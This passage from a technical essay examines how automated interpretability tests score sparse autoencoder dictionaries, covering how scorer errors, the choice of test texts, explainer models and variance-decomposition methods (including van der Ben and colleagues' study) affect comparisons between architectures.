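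The floor may also differ between dictionaries. A random window can activate the latent by chance, and unless the pipeline removes such windows, "none" is the wrong answer for them. In a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, an average latent fires on 0.5% of tokens. If the tokens were independent, a window of 21 tokens would have a 10% chance of containing an activation, so about one of the ten random windows would activate the latent. The table gives the resulting score for always answering "none".

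| L0 | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 320 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Always answering "none" would score higher on sparser and wider dictionaries, which also tend to score higher on SAEBench. The real differences in this floor are probably smaller than in the table, because some latents fire far more often than others and activations tend to cluster in the same texts. A perfect description would also score 1 whatever the floor. Still, some of the advantage of sparse and wide dictionaries could come from the scoring rule rather than clearer latents. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because always answering "none" scores 0.5 however many windows are active.

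### Is the test close to its ceiling?

Published averages are well below 1, and they differ between sufficiently different kinds of units. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score was 0.53 for the 32 most active neurons on each token and 0.83 for an SAE with 262,000 latents. On Gemma 2 9B, the medians were 0.59 for neurons and 0.74 for the largest SAE. Saturation of the whole test therefore can't fully explain why SAE architectures score about the same.

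Part of the test could still be saturated even if the overall score is far from the ceiling. Half the texts in these tests were inactive, so a latent with an overall score of 0.74 could score 100% on the inactive texts and only 48% on the active ones.

Texts that every description gets right carry no information about which description is better. If scorers always rejected SAEBench's ten random windows, only the four active windows could produce a gap between two dictionaries:

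gap in score = (4/14) × gap on the active windows

The ten random windows would add neither information nor noise, so the test with all fourteen windows would have exactly the same discriminative power as one with only the other four.

Texts that are too hard are worse, because the scorer's guesses add noise. Suppose researchers replace the ten random windows with texts so similar to the active ones that the scorer can only guess on them, but it still finds about 70% of the active windows. The gap in the number of right answers stays the same, but the noise from the answers roughly doubles, which halves the discriminative power if no other noise matters. The most useful inactive texts are those that some descriptions rule out and others don't. In EleutherAI's test, accuracy recovered as the other latents became less similar, so researchers could adjust the difficulty by choosing how similar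 those latents are.

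## Do the language models that explain and score set the limit?

Even with well-chosen texts, a latent's score depends on the explainer, a language model that writes a short description of the latent, and the scorer, a second model that applies the description to texts. Information about the latent can be lost in three ways. The explainer may miss the pattern, as it did when it described a latent for "blind" as various types of nouns. The pattern may be too complicated for a short description, even if the explainer identifies it correctly. Or the scorer may misapply a good description, for instance by overlooking a text about a turbine's whine when the description is "musical pitch and tuning".

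All three tend to lower scores, but they narrow the gap between two dictionaries only if they lower the better one's score more. If the explainer fails on a random third of the latents in both dictionaries, and those latents drop to the same chance score, the gap between the averages shrinks by a third. A limit on length most lowers the score of the dictionary with the more complicated latents, so it could cancel or even reverse that dictionary's advantage.

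### How a scorer's mistakes shrink a gap

Suppose a dictionary's descriptions fit a share p of the texts that activate their latents. The scorer answers "yes" with probability a when a description fits the text and with probability b when it doesn't. The share of "yes" answers is then

ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

If a and b are the same for two dictionaries, the b on its own cancels when we subtract one dictionary's result from the other's. A true difference d in the share of fitting texts therefore appears as

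measured difference = (a − b)d

With a = 0.85 and b = 0.15, a difference of 0.10 shrinks to 0.07. The same factor of 0.7 applies to inactive texts, where "yes" is the wrong answer, so balanced accuracy moves 30% closer to 0.5. A perfect description would score 0.85.

As with the correction for chance, rescaling a gap doesn't by itself change how easy it is to detect. But the scorer's mistakes also add random errors on each text, which matter most when there are few texts per latent. Suppose the true shares average 0.80 in one dictionary and 0.70 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between latents. With four active texts per latent, as in SAEBench, this scorer's mistakes would reduce the discriminative power by about 23%, compared with 2% for 100 active texts.

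The more serious problem is that a and b may differ between dictionaries. It's easier to check a text for the word "Security" than for the idea of legal liability. Suppose dictionary A's latents respond to ideas and their descriptions fit 90% of active texts, while B's respond to single words and their descriptions fit 80%. The scorer has a = 0.85 and b = 0.15 for ideas, but a = 0.95 and b = 0.05 for words. The measured shares are

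A: 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.78

B: 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.77

Most of the gap has disappeared. If the descriptions in both dictionaries had fitted 85% of active texts, B would have scored 0.07 higher even though its descriptions fitted no better. A fixed correction can't remove this bias, so researchers would have to measure the scorer's error rates separately for each dictionary.

*FADE*, a framework for evaluating descriptions (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), provides some evidence on how large these errors are. Puri, Jain and colleagues had several language models rate whether texts expressed a described concept clearly, partly or not at all, and compared the ratings with about 288,000 from GPT-4o. If we treat GPT-4o's ratings as correct and count only "clearly" as a "yes", we can calculate a minimum for a − b. It is a minimum because some disagreements on texts without the concept will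 be ratings of "partly", which aren't false "yes" answers.

| Scorer | Agreement on "clearly" | Agreement on "not at all" | Minimum a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.6% | 88.7% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.3% | 93.4% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.6% | 82.0% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3% | 77.4% | 0.48 |

SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini as its scorer. If GPT-4o mini's scores preserved 73% of a real gap, a perfect scorer would widen the measured gap by 37%, for example from 0.010 to about 0.014, which isn't enough to turn a near-tie into a clear win. But this estimate leaves out the texts that GPT-4o rated "partly", on which GPT-4o mini agreed only 45% of the time, and GPT-4o also makes mistakes.

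### What stronger models change

In its 2023 work on neurons, OpenAI found that average scores rose with more capable explainer models, although people wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them.

Paulo and colleagues varied the explainer and the scorer separately for SAE latents. The table gives median scores.

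| Model or person | Explainer: fuzzing | Explainer: detection | Explainer: simulation | Scorer: fuzzing | Scorer: detection | Scorer: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 | – | – | – |

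The 8B model's fuzzing and detection results are identical as explainer and as scorer, down to the quartiles, so one set may be a copying error. Taken at face value, moving from the 8B model to the 70B model in either role adds 0.04 to 0.06. That is at least as much as Paulo and colleagues gained on Gemma 2 9B by going from a dictionary of 16,000 latents to one of 131,000 (0.03 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection). Someone comparing papers that used different language models could easily confuse the effect of the model with the effect of the dictionary.

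Fuzzing and detection scores stop improving beyond the 70B model. Human descriptions score no better on these tasks, but they score 0.06 higher than Claude's on simulation. This comparison covers only 100 latents, but it agrees with OpenAI's finding, which also came from simulation. Human descriptions apparently include something that helps predict activation strengths but doesn't help with a yes-or-no test. If those tests can miss a difference between two descriptions of one latent, they can also miss differences between dictionaries.

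Simulation also benefits from a better scorer. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with Claude as the simulation scorer for 100 latents, simulation's rank correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. We would expect this if the weaker scorer's mistakes were partly random.

These tests compared models rather than dictionaries, so none of them shows whether a stronger scorer widens the gap between dictionaries. The shrinkage formula gives a prediction if error rates don't depend on the dictionary. With the same descriptions, the median fuzzing score is 0.20 above chance when Llama 8B is the scorer and 0.26 above chance when Llama 70B is, so gaps in fuzzing scores should be about 30% wider with Llama 70B. Gaps in detection scores should be 20% wider. Switching from Llama 70B to Claude should not widen them further on either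 task.

EleutherAI found that scores from scorers of different sizes correlate, and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one scorer's results into another's. If a single straight line converted the scores for every latent in every dictionary, changing the scorer would never change which dictionary had the higher average.

### Better descriptions and two sizes of dictionary

Puri and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they scored two dictionaries with two sets of descriptions. Both dictionaries were Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents and the other with about 65,000. One set of descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes them. They produced the other set after improving the explainer's prompt and the preparation of the text.

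The evaluation used three measures of how well a description matches a latent's activity. To measure clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the score depends on how far the latent's activations on these texts exceed those on ordinary texts. The score runs from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. Responsiveness uses the same scale, but compares natural texts that a language model judged to contain the concept with those it judged not to. Purity is high if the latent's strongest activations fall only on texts that contain the concept.

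| Measure | Neuronpedia: 16,000 | Neuronpedia: 65,000 | Gap | Improved: 16,000 | Improved: 65,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Responsiveness | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Purity | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Better descriptions raised all six scores. The gap between the two dictionaries more than doubled on responsiveness, but it narrowed on clarity and hardly changed on purity. The new descriptions raised the smaller dictionary's clarity score by as much as the two dictionaries had differed on clarity under the old descriptions. Puri and colleagues had refined the prompt using their own measures, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

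The smaller dictionary scores higher in every row, whereas wider dictionaries generally score higher on SAEBench and in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. Puri and colleagues suspect that a wider dictionary splits concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to name each one exactly. Their example is a latent for the expression "under someone's belt" that had the description "belt". Natural texts that strongly activate the latent contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. But when a language model writes new texts about belts, few use the expression, so clarity is low.

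If this is right, the explainer's errors lower the scores of wider dictionaries more than those of narrower ones. Detection with random inactive texts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the explanation "belt" is good enough to pass that test. This may be one reason the tests give conflicting results about width, although differences in sparsity between the two dictionaries could also contribute.

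Other changes to the explainer had smaller effects, except when the model was very weak. The table shows clarity for latents in the 16,000-latent dictionary.

| Change | Clarity before | Clarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Worked examples in the prompt: 0 to 20 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Activating texts: 5 to 50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
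| Activation strengths as numbers instead of marked words | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Responsiveness depended less on the explainer, rising only from 0.75 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.80 with GPT-4o. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, showing the explainer 40 activating texts instead of 10 raised both fuzzing and detection scores by 0.03, and showing it 60 gave no further improvement.

More recent work suggests that a description written in a single attempt still misses information that a language model could find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent propose competing explanations, test them on prompts written for the purpose, and refine them. For Gemma-2 models, the agent's explanations were better than those written in a single attempt.

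In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free-form descriptions with a structured language for describing patterns in text. The structured descriptions were shorter and more consistent, but only matched the free-form ones in accuracy, so vague wording is probably not what limits the accuracy of most descriptions.

These studies compare ways of describing latents, so they don't show whether better descriptions would separate dictionaries. Neither does the work of van der Ben and colleagues, who compared two explainers by how consistently latents kept their scores. The mixed results from the two Gemma Scope dictionaries are the most direct evidence here, and they don't support a general rule that better models widen the score gaps between dictionaries.

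### Taking the description away

Another way to find out how much the description loses is to score latents without one. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI did this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, using intruder detection, the five-text test described above. They marked the active tokens in the four texts that activate the latent and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, which doesn't activate it, so that the marks alone wouldn't identify the intruder. The intruder also had to activate some other latent. Random guessing gives a score of 0.20.

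They trained TopK SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and did the task themselves for 105 latents. They found the intruder 64% of the time, or 78% when the active texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

The 64% average means that people recognised the intruder in 55% of the trials, if they guessed at random in the rest (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.64). These people judged without an explainer or descriptions, so part of the shortfall in automated scores must come from the latents, whose weaker activations often follow no pattern that a person can see in 32 tokens.

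Language models can stand in for people on this task if they are strong enough. The correlation with human scores was 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.80 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other. People mostly gave higher scores than Claude did, so the model underestimated how clear the latents were rather than finding patterns that people couldn't see.

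Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, which is 7 points above chance, while people were 44 points above chance. If its failures were equally common in all dictionaries, the gaps it found between them would be about a sixth as large as those people would find. A judge this weak would limit how well scores separate dictionaries, but the stronger models are far more accurate.

A scoring model's training matters as well as its size. Paulo and Belrose also scored latents with an embedding model, a small network that turns texts into vectors, by checking whether active texts lay closer to one another than to inactive ones. With an off-the-shelf model of 400 million parameters, the correlation with human intruder scores was 0.42. Fine-tuning the model on texts from about 300 latents of another dictionary raised the correlation to 0.78. They suspect that the original model didn't correctly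 interpret the marks around active tokens.

### Where the information goes

The same 105 latents also had fuzzing and detection scores, which rely on descriptions. The table gives their correlations with human intruder scores.

| Automated test | Uses a description | Marks tokens | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | No | Yes | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | Yes | 0.77 |
| Detection | Yes | No | 0.48 |

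Fuzzing and automated intruder detection agree with people about equally well, although only fuzzing relies on a description. This suggests that descriptions don't lose much of what separates clear latents from muddled ones. Detection scoring agrees with people much less, and it is the only one of the three that doesn't show the judge which tokens matter. For ranking latents, hiding this seems to lose more information than putting the pattern into words. However, the human task also had marked tokens, which may favour tests with the same format.

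Descriptions usually leave out how strongly the latent activates. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same latent and asked it to find the intruder, which differed only in activation strength. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, the model found it 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations of the same latent therefore often fall on noticeably different texts. A description such as "cricket matches" doesn't include this difference, and a yes-or-no test wouldn't reward a description that did.

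Intruder detection removes two of the three places where information can be lost, but it might well produce gaps between dictionaries similar to those from fuzzing, because the two tests rank latents in similar ways. Paulo and Belrose also applied intruder detection to Gemma Scope SAEs and to skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, but there they compared scoring methods rather than dictionaries. Its correlation with fuzzing was 0.83 for 50 Gemma latents and 0.70 for 230 Pythia latents. A correlation within one dictionary can't prove that the gaps between dictionaries would be similar.

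Intruder detection would probably produce some of the same ties, because single-token latents such as the one for "Security" are very easy there too. That word is marked in four of the texts, and a different word is marked in the fifth.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. The researchers used intruder detection to compare the latents they rated most and least stable. They found no difference when they matched the two groups on how often the latents fired, because almost no latent in that frequency range was clearly interpretable. A broader sample showed a correlation between stability and interpretability, but part of it came from latents for amino acids, which were stable and interpretable by construction. Intruder detection doesn't require a written description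 of each latent, but the results were still affected by easy latents in one sample and by the other sample consisting almost entirely of latents that were too hard to interpret.

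## Do evaluation choices move the score more than the architecture does?

Most of the studies of test texts and judging models changed one part of the evaluation at a time, and few also changed the dictionary. Van der Ben and colleagues changed both the architecture and four parts of the evaluation to compare their effects. They conclude that the evaluation choices together account for more of the variation in scores than architecture does, for every measure and both language models they tested. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing scores from two papers, but it is weaker evidence about architectures that one team has tested with the same evaluation.

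### The set-up

Van der Ben and colleagues ran their experiments on dictionaries for two language models. For Pythia-160M, they used three SAEBench dictionaries with 16,384 latents each. For Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, they trained their own, with 51,200 or 65,536 latents. The main dictionary for each model was a BatchTopK SAE with k = 160.

| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4, Wikipedia, code from GitHub |
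| Draw | Five random sets of ten texts, each from a latent's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original description and three paraphrases |
| Architecture | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU |

Each corpus supplied 10,000 texts of 32 tokens. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The target was about 250 active latents per condition, but the actual number ranged from 100 to 267.

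They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, a measure from Puri and colleagues. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept (0, 1 or 2), and the pipeline discards the texts rated 1. It then sorts the rest by how strongly they activate the latent, strongest first. At each text that contains the concept, it calculates the share of texts so far that contain it, and purity is the average of these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four texts contain the concept, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. If only the first lacks it, purity falls to (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.64.

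### Do latents keep their scores?

The first analysis uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. The ICC depends on how much latents differ as well as on how noisy the test is. In the earlier example of dictionaries with clear and muddled latents, each score moved by about 0.05 on a retest, which is a variance of 0.0025, and the ICC was 0.88. If the latents had been nearly alike, with lasting scores that had a standard deviation of only 0.025, the result would have been

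ICC = 0.000625 / (0.000625 + 0.0025) = 0.20

although the test would have been exactly as noisy.

The table gives the results for Pythia, followed by those for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
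| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly changes which latents score well on simulation or detection, and changing the explainer has a moderate effect. Changing the texts removes most of the consistency in which latents score well. One Pythia latent got nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test texts, and that checking whether descriptions agree won't reveal it.

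Detection scores are more repeatable than their low ICCs suggest. The published figures for Pythia imply that a latent's score typically moved by about 0.05 between draws, which is the effect of one changed answer in a test with ten active and ten inactive texts. The ICC is as low as 0.18 because the latents' underlying scores hardly differed from one another.

The same applies to fuzzing, where average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57. A test can't rank latents consistently if nearly all of them score close to chance. Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable, but that may be true only of their version. The median fuzzing score in the 2024 tests of the pipeline was about 0.76, and in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, fuzzing agreed with human judgements better than detection did.

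Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring latents from different runs. They divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on either list, then divided the result by its value for random lists, so 1 means no better than chance. Across draws on Pythia, this ratio was 0.8 for simulation, 1.7 for purity, 2.1 for detection and 6.2 for fuzzing. Two lists of ten therefore shared less than one latent for detection and about two for fuzzing. Across paraphrases, two detection lists typically shared nine.

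This matters to researchers who pick a few high-scoring latents to study or use for steering. Ties may account for some of the instability in detection scores. The detection scores in the paper's worked examples are all 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. If dozens of latents share the highest scores, which ten get picked is partly arbitrary.

### Dividing up the variance

To compare the five influences, van der Ben and colleagues fitted a random-effects model, which treats each corpus, draw or architecture as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much variance each kind of choice adds. The table gives the percentage of the variance due to each.

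| Model | Measure | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
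| Apertus | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Architecture accounts for 0 to 3% of the variation in score in every row except detection on Apertus. The largest source of variation is the corpus or the draw in every row except fuzzing on Apertus, where it is the wording.

Some of these shares differ between the paper's text and its table. For simulation on Pythia, the draw's share is 59% in the text and 50% in the table. For detection on Apertus, the text gives 11% for architecture and 50% for corpus, while the table gives 15% and 46%. These differences don't change the overall conclusion.

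More seriously, the table can't show architecture's share of all the variation in scores. The paper's formula includes lasting differences between latents in the total, but each row already adds up to about 100% without them.

The evaluation shares also seem to include changes that cancel out in an average. Suppose one latent scores 0.3 in the first draw and 0.7 in the second, and another does the opposite. The average stays at 0.5, but both latents add to the variance between draws. Multiplying the total variance in each experiment by 1 − ICC isolates the variance within latents. For simulation on Pythia, this gives shares of 39, 48, 5 and 5% for the evaluation choices and 2% for architecture, which almost exactly matches the published row.

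A latent in one dictionary has no counterpart in another, so architecture's share can't include changes in an individual latent's score. It reflects only the differences between three average scores. The table therefore compares how much individual latents' scores change when the evaluation changes with how much the dictionaries' averages differ, and the first will nearly always be larger.

A fairer comparison uses averages for both. The next table, for Pythia, shows the gap between the highest and lowest average when each choice changes.

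| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.138 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| Draw | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.321 |
| Explainer | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| Architecture | 0.154 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

Architecture now has the second-largest effect on simulation and detection, ties for second on fuzzing and comes third on purity. It matters more than the explainer on all four measures. So the choice of texts outweighs architecture, but not every evaluation choice on the list does.

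The estimate for architecture is also imprecise because it comes from only three dictionaries, each of which counts as one group in the model. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends at least five groups, since the variance estimate may be inaccurate or zero with fewer. *Fixed or random?* calls such thresholds arbitrary and reports that psychologists ask for 10 to 20 groups. With three groups, even under ideal conditions, a 95% interval for the variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. The results are good evidence about these three dictionaries, but not about how much architectures vary in general.

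### How large are the differences between architectures?

Van der Ben and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The largest value on Pythia is for Matryoshka against ReLU on simulation. Matryoshka averages 0.602 with a standard deviation of 0.435, and ReLU averages 0.756 with a standard deviation of 0.221. For equal numbers of latents, the pooled standard deviation is √((0.435² + 0.221²)/2) = 0.345, so

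d = (0.602 − 0.756) / 0.345 = −0.45

The paper gives a d of −0.44 for this pair of dictionaries. For the same pair, d is 0.01 on fuzzing, −0.10 on purity, and about 0.19 on detection, where Matryoshka is ahead. Which of the two dictionaries scores better therefore depends on the measure.

Cohen's d shows how much two groups of latents overlap, but it doesn't grow with the number of latents, so it can't show whether the difference between their averages could be due to chance. With 250 latents per dictionary, the standard error of the difference in average simulation scores is about 0.345 × √(2/250) = 0.031. The gap of 0.154 is about five times that, so two dictionaries' averages can differ clearly even when the effect is "small to medium".

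The text describes every difference between architectures on Apertus as small, but the published averages are inconsistent with that. BatchTopK scores 0.700 on detection, Matryoshka 0.619 and ReLU 0.618. The difference between BatchTopK and Matryoshka gives an effect size (d) of about 0.7, which is close to large.

That gap may not come from the architecture. In the experiment that compared explainers, the same BatchTopK dictionary, with the same explainer and scorer, scored only 0.617 on detection, practically equal to the other two architectures. Its standard deviation was also lower, at 0.052 compared with 0.152 in the architecture experiment. Matryoshka's was 0.055. The BatchTopK figure in the architecture comparison therefore probably comes from a different sample of latents or texts. If so, the evaluation explains the only row of the variance table where architecture seemed to matter.

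The Apertus dictionaries also aren't matched on sparsity (L0). According to the published training figures, about 160 latents are active on each token in the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, compared with about 4,080 in the ReLU dictionary, which is nearly as many as the activation vector's 4,096 entries. Yet the ReLU dictionary scores almost the same as Matryoshka on detection. A test that uses only each latent's ten strongest texts apparently doesn't penalise a dictionary for being barely sparse.

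### Why the draws moved the averages so far

Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, and warn that this stability hides changes in individual latents. They are right about detection and fuzzing, where random changes in single latents largely cancel out. But the averages for simulation and purity changed greatly between draws.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
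|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.554 | 0.623 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.559 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.398 | 0.283 |

Something about each random draw must have affected all the latents alike. If each latent had its own independent draw, the average over 239 Pythia latents would typically move by only about 0.02, which is too little to explain the observed change. The draws also had nearly the same effect on two unrelated language models, with a correlation above 0.99 between the two rows for simulation. A shared random seed may have picked the same positions, in the same order, from every latent's list of its 100 strongest texts.

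These shifts also distort the ICC. Van der Ben and colleagues take the negative values for simulation to mean that its rankings are less consistent than chance. But they used the one-way form, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that this form is invalid and misleading when the average differs systematically between conditions. Once each draw's average is subtracted, the Pythia figures imply an ICC of about 0.12, which is still poor but not worse than chance.

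The paper defines simulation as predicting activity on each token, but its printed prompt has the scorer give one number per text. A correlation over a few texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens. With only ten texts, two unrelated sets of numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.33 in either direction, since the standard deviation is 1/√9. If the experiments used this prompt, the results are weak evidence about simulation as OpenAI designed it.

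The detection prompt appears to reuse instructions from fuzzing. It includes an instruction to return 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although detection texts have no marked tokens. This might be why detection averaged only 0.60 to 0.70, even though the test used the strongest active texts, which should be the easiest.

### When a corpus ought to change the score

A latent can respond to different things in two corpora, and a good test should then score it differently on each. One Pythia latent fires on bacteria and infections in the Pile, and on computer viruses in GitHub code. Another was described as firing on product descriptions in the Pile and on "disclosures, revelations, or directives" in Wikipedia. Its simulation score was 0.81 on the Pile and 0.44 on Wikipedia. Of the 258 latents that fired on the Pile, 190 fired on all four corpora.

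Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which they class as general web text. The Pile also contains scientific papers and code, so specialised latents could account for part of that difference. More importantly, changing the corpus also changes the test texts, so the corpus share includes the kind of noise that appears between draws from a single corpus. Researchers would need several draws from each corpus to separate that noise from the effect of the corpus itself.

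### Comparisons within one pipeline

Whether these effects undermine a comparison depends on whether both dictionaries went through the same evaluation. A dictionary's average score can be written as

score = d + e + i

where d depends on the dictionary, e on the evaluation and i on the particular combination of the two. If dictionaries A and B go through the same evaluation, e cancels:

gap = (d_A − d_B) + (i_A − i_B)

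If A is scored with evaluation 1 and B with evaluation 2, the gap between their scores also includes e₁ − e₂, which can be larger than any real difference. The BatchTopK dictionary for Pythia scores 0.705 on simulation with texts from the Pile and 0.567 with GitHub code. This difference of 0.138 is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst architectures. Someone who saw the two scores in separate papers could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the dictionary.

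When dictionaries are compared under the same evaluation, the choice of evaluation can mislead only if it affects architectures differently. Van der Ben and colleagues couldn't measure this because they varied the evaluation only for BatchTopK dictionaries. But they did run the same five draws on two BatchTopK dictionaries, one for each language model, and almost all of the change in scores was common to both. The simulation averages moved by about 0.6, while the gap between the Pythia and Apertus dictionaries stayed between −0.004 and 0.068. On purity, the averages moved by more than 0.3 and the gap stayed between −0.005 and 0.025.

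Other work confirms that a fixed pipeline can detect real differences. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares stable latents, which reappear when researchers retrain a dictionary from another random seed, with unstable ones, which don't. The share of latents with a perfect detection score was about 4.5 times as large in the stable group. Single-token latents don't seem to explain this gap, since the unstable group had lower token entropy and included many latents for punctuation and word fragments. This study compares groups of latents rather than architectures, but the clear lead of skip transcoders over SAEs also came from a single pipeline.

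Differences between evaluation pipelines are a good reason to distrust comparisons across papers, but they can't explain why the architectures tie in SAEBench, which evaluates them all the same way. That tie must come from similar dictionaries, a test that doesn't detect their differences, or noise within the pipeline.

Scoring latents without descriptions, as some have proposed, would remove the effects of the explainer and the wording, but not the effect of the choice of texts. The explainer and the wording together make up only 9 to 22% of the published shares for simulation, detection and purity.

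### The stability check and the reporting list

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for researchers to run before they attribute a difference in scores to architecture. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times, varying one factor, by default the random draw. They calculate the ICC, which should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between lists of top latents, which should be at least twice what chance would give. None of the four measures in the study passes this check, because the highest ICC across draws is 0.35.

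The check would show that a list of the "ten most interpretable latents" would probably change if the latents were scored on new texts. It is less useful for comparing dictionaries, because the intraclass correlation (ICC) can be high when two dictionaries tie and low when they clearly differ.

The second proposal is a list of what every paper should report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter |
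| Sampling | Number of active texts and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | ICC, overlap of top latents, or both |

With this list, readers could see whether a paper tested only strong activations or all levels, and whether a simulation score came from a single draw. But the list omits the scorer, even though a weaker scorer lowers the scores. It also omits the scoring prompts, the choice of inactive texts and the dictionary's L0, all of which affect how to read the study's own results.

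*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* calls for language-model benchmarks in general to report the full specifications of their pipeline and, ideally, a range of scores across reasonable versions of it. In its tests, o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% on a materials-science benchmark when it lost access to tools.

For dictionaries, the most useful range to report would be the range of the gap between two dictionaries' scores. Researchers could test both dictionaries on the same set of corpora and draws, and report how often each one scored higher. If A leads B by 0.02 on every corpus and draw, the lead doesn't depend on a particular choice of texts, however much the two scores rise and fall together. Van der Ben and colleagues needed about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours to run five draws on one Pythia dictionary, so doing the same for two would take about 12,000 calls.

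## How large a gap can be trusted, and how many latents must be sampled?

Even when two dictionaries go through exactly the same evaluation, the gap between their scores depends partly on which latents the researchers happened to sample. If single latents' scores have a standard deviation σ, and researchers score n latents from each dictionary, then

standard error of the gap = σ √(2/n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this. Chance alone would produce a gap larger than the margin only one time in twenty.

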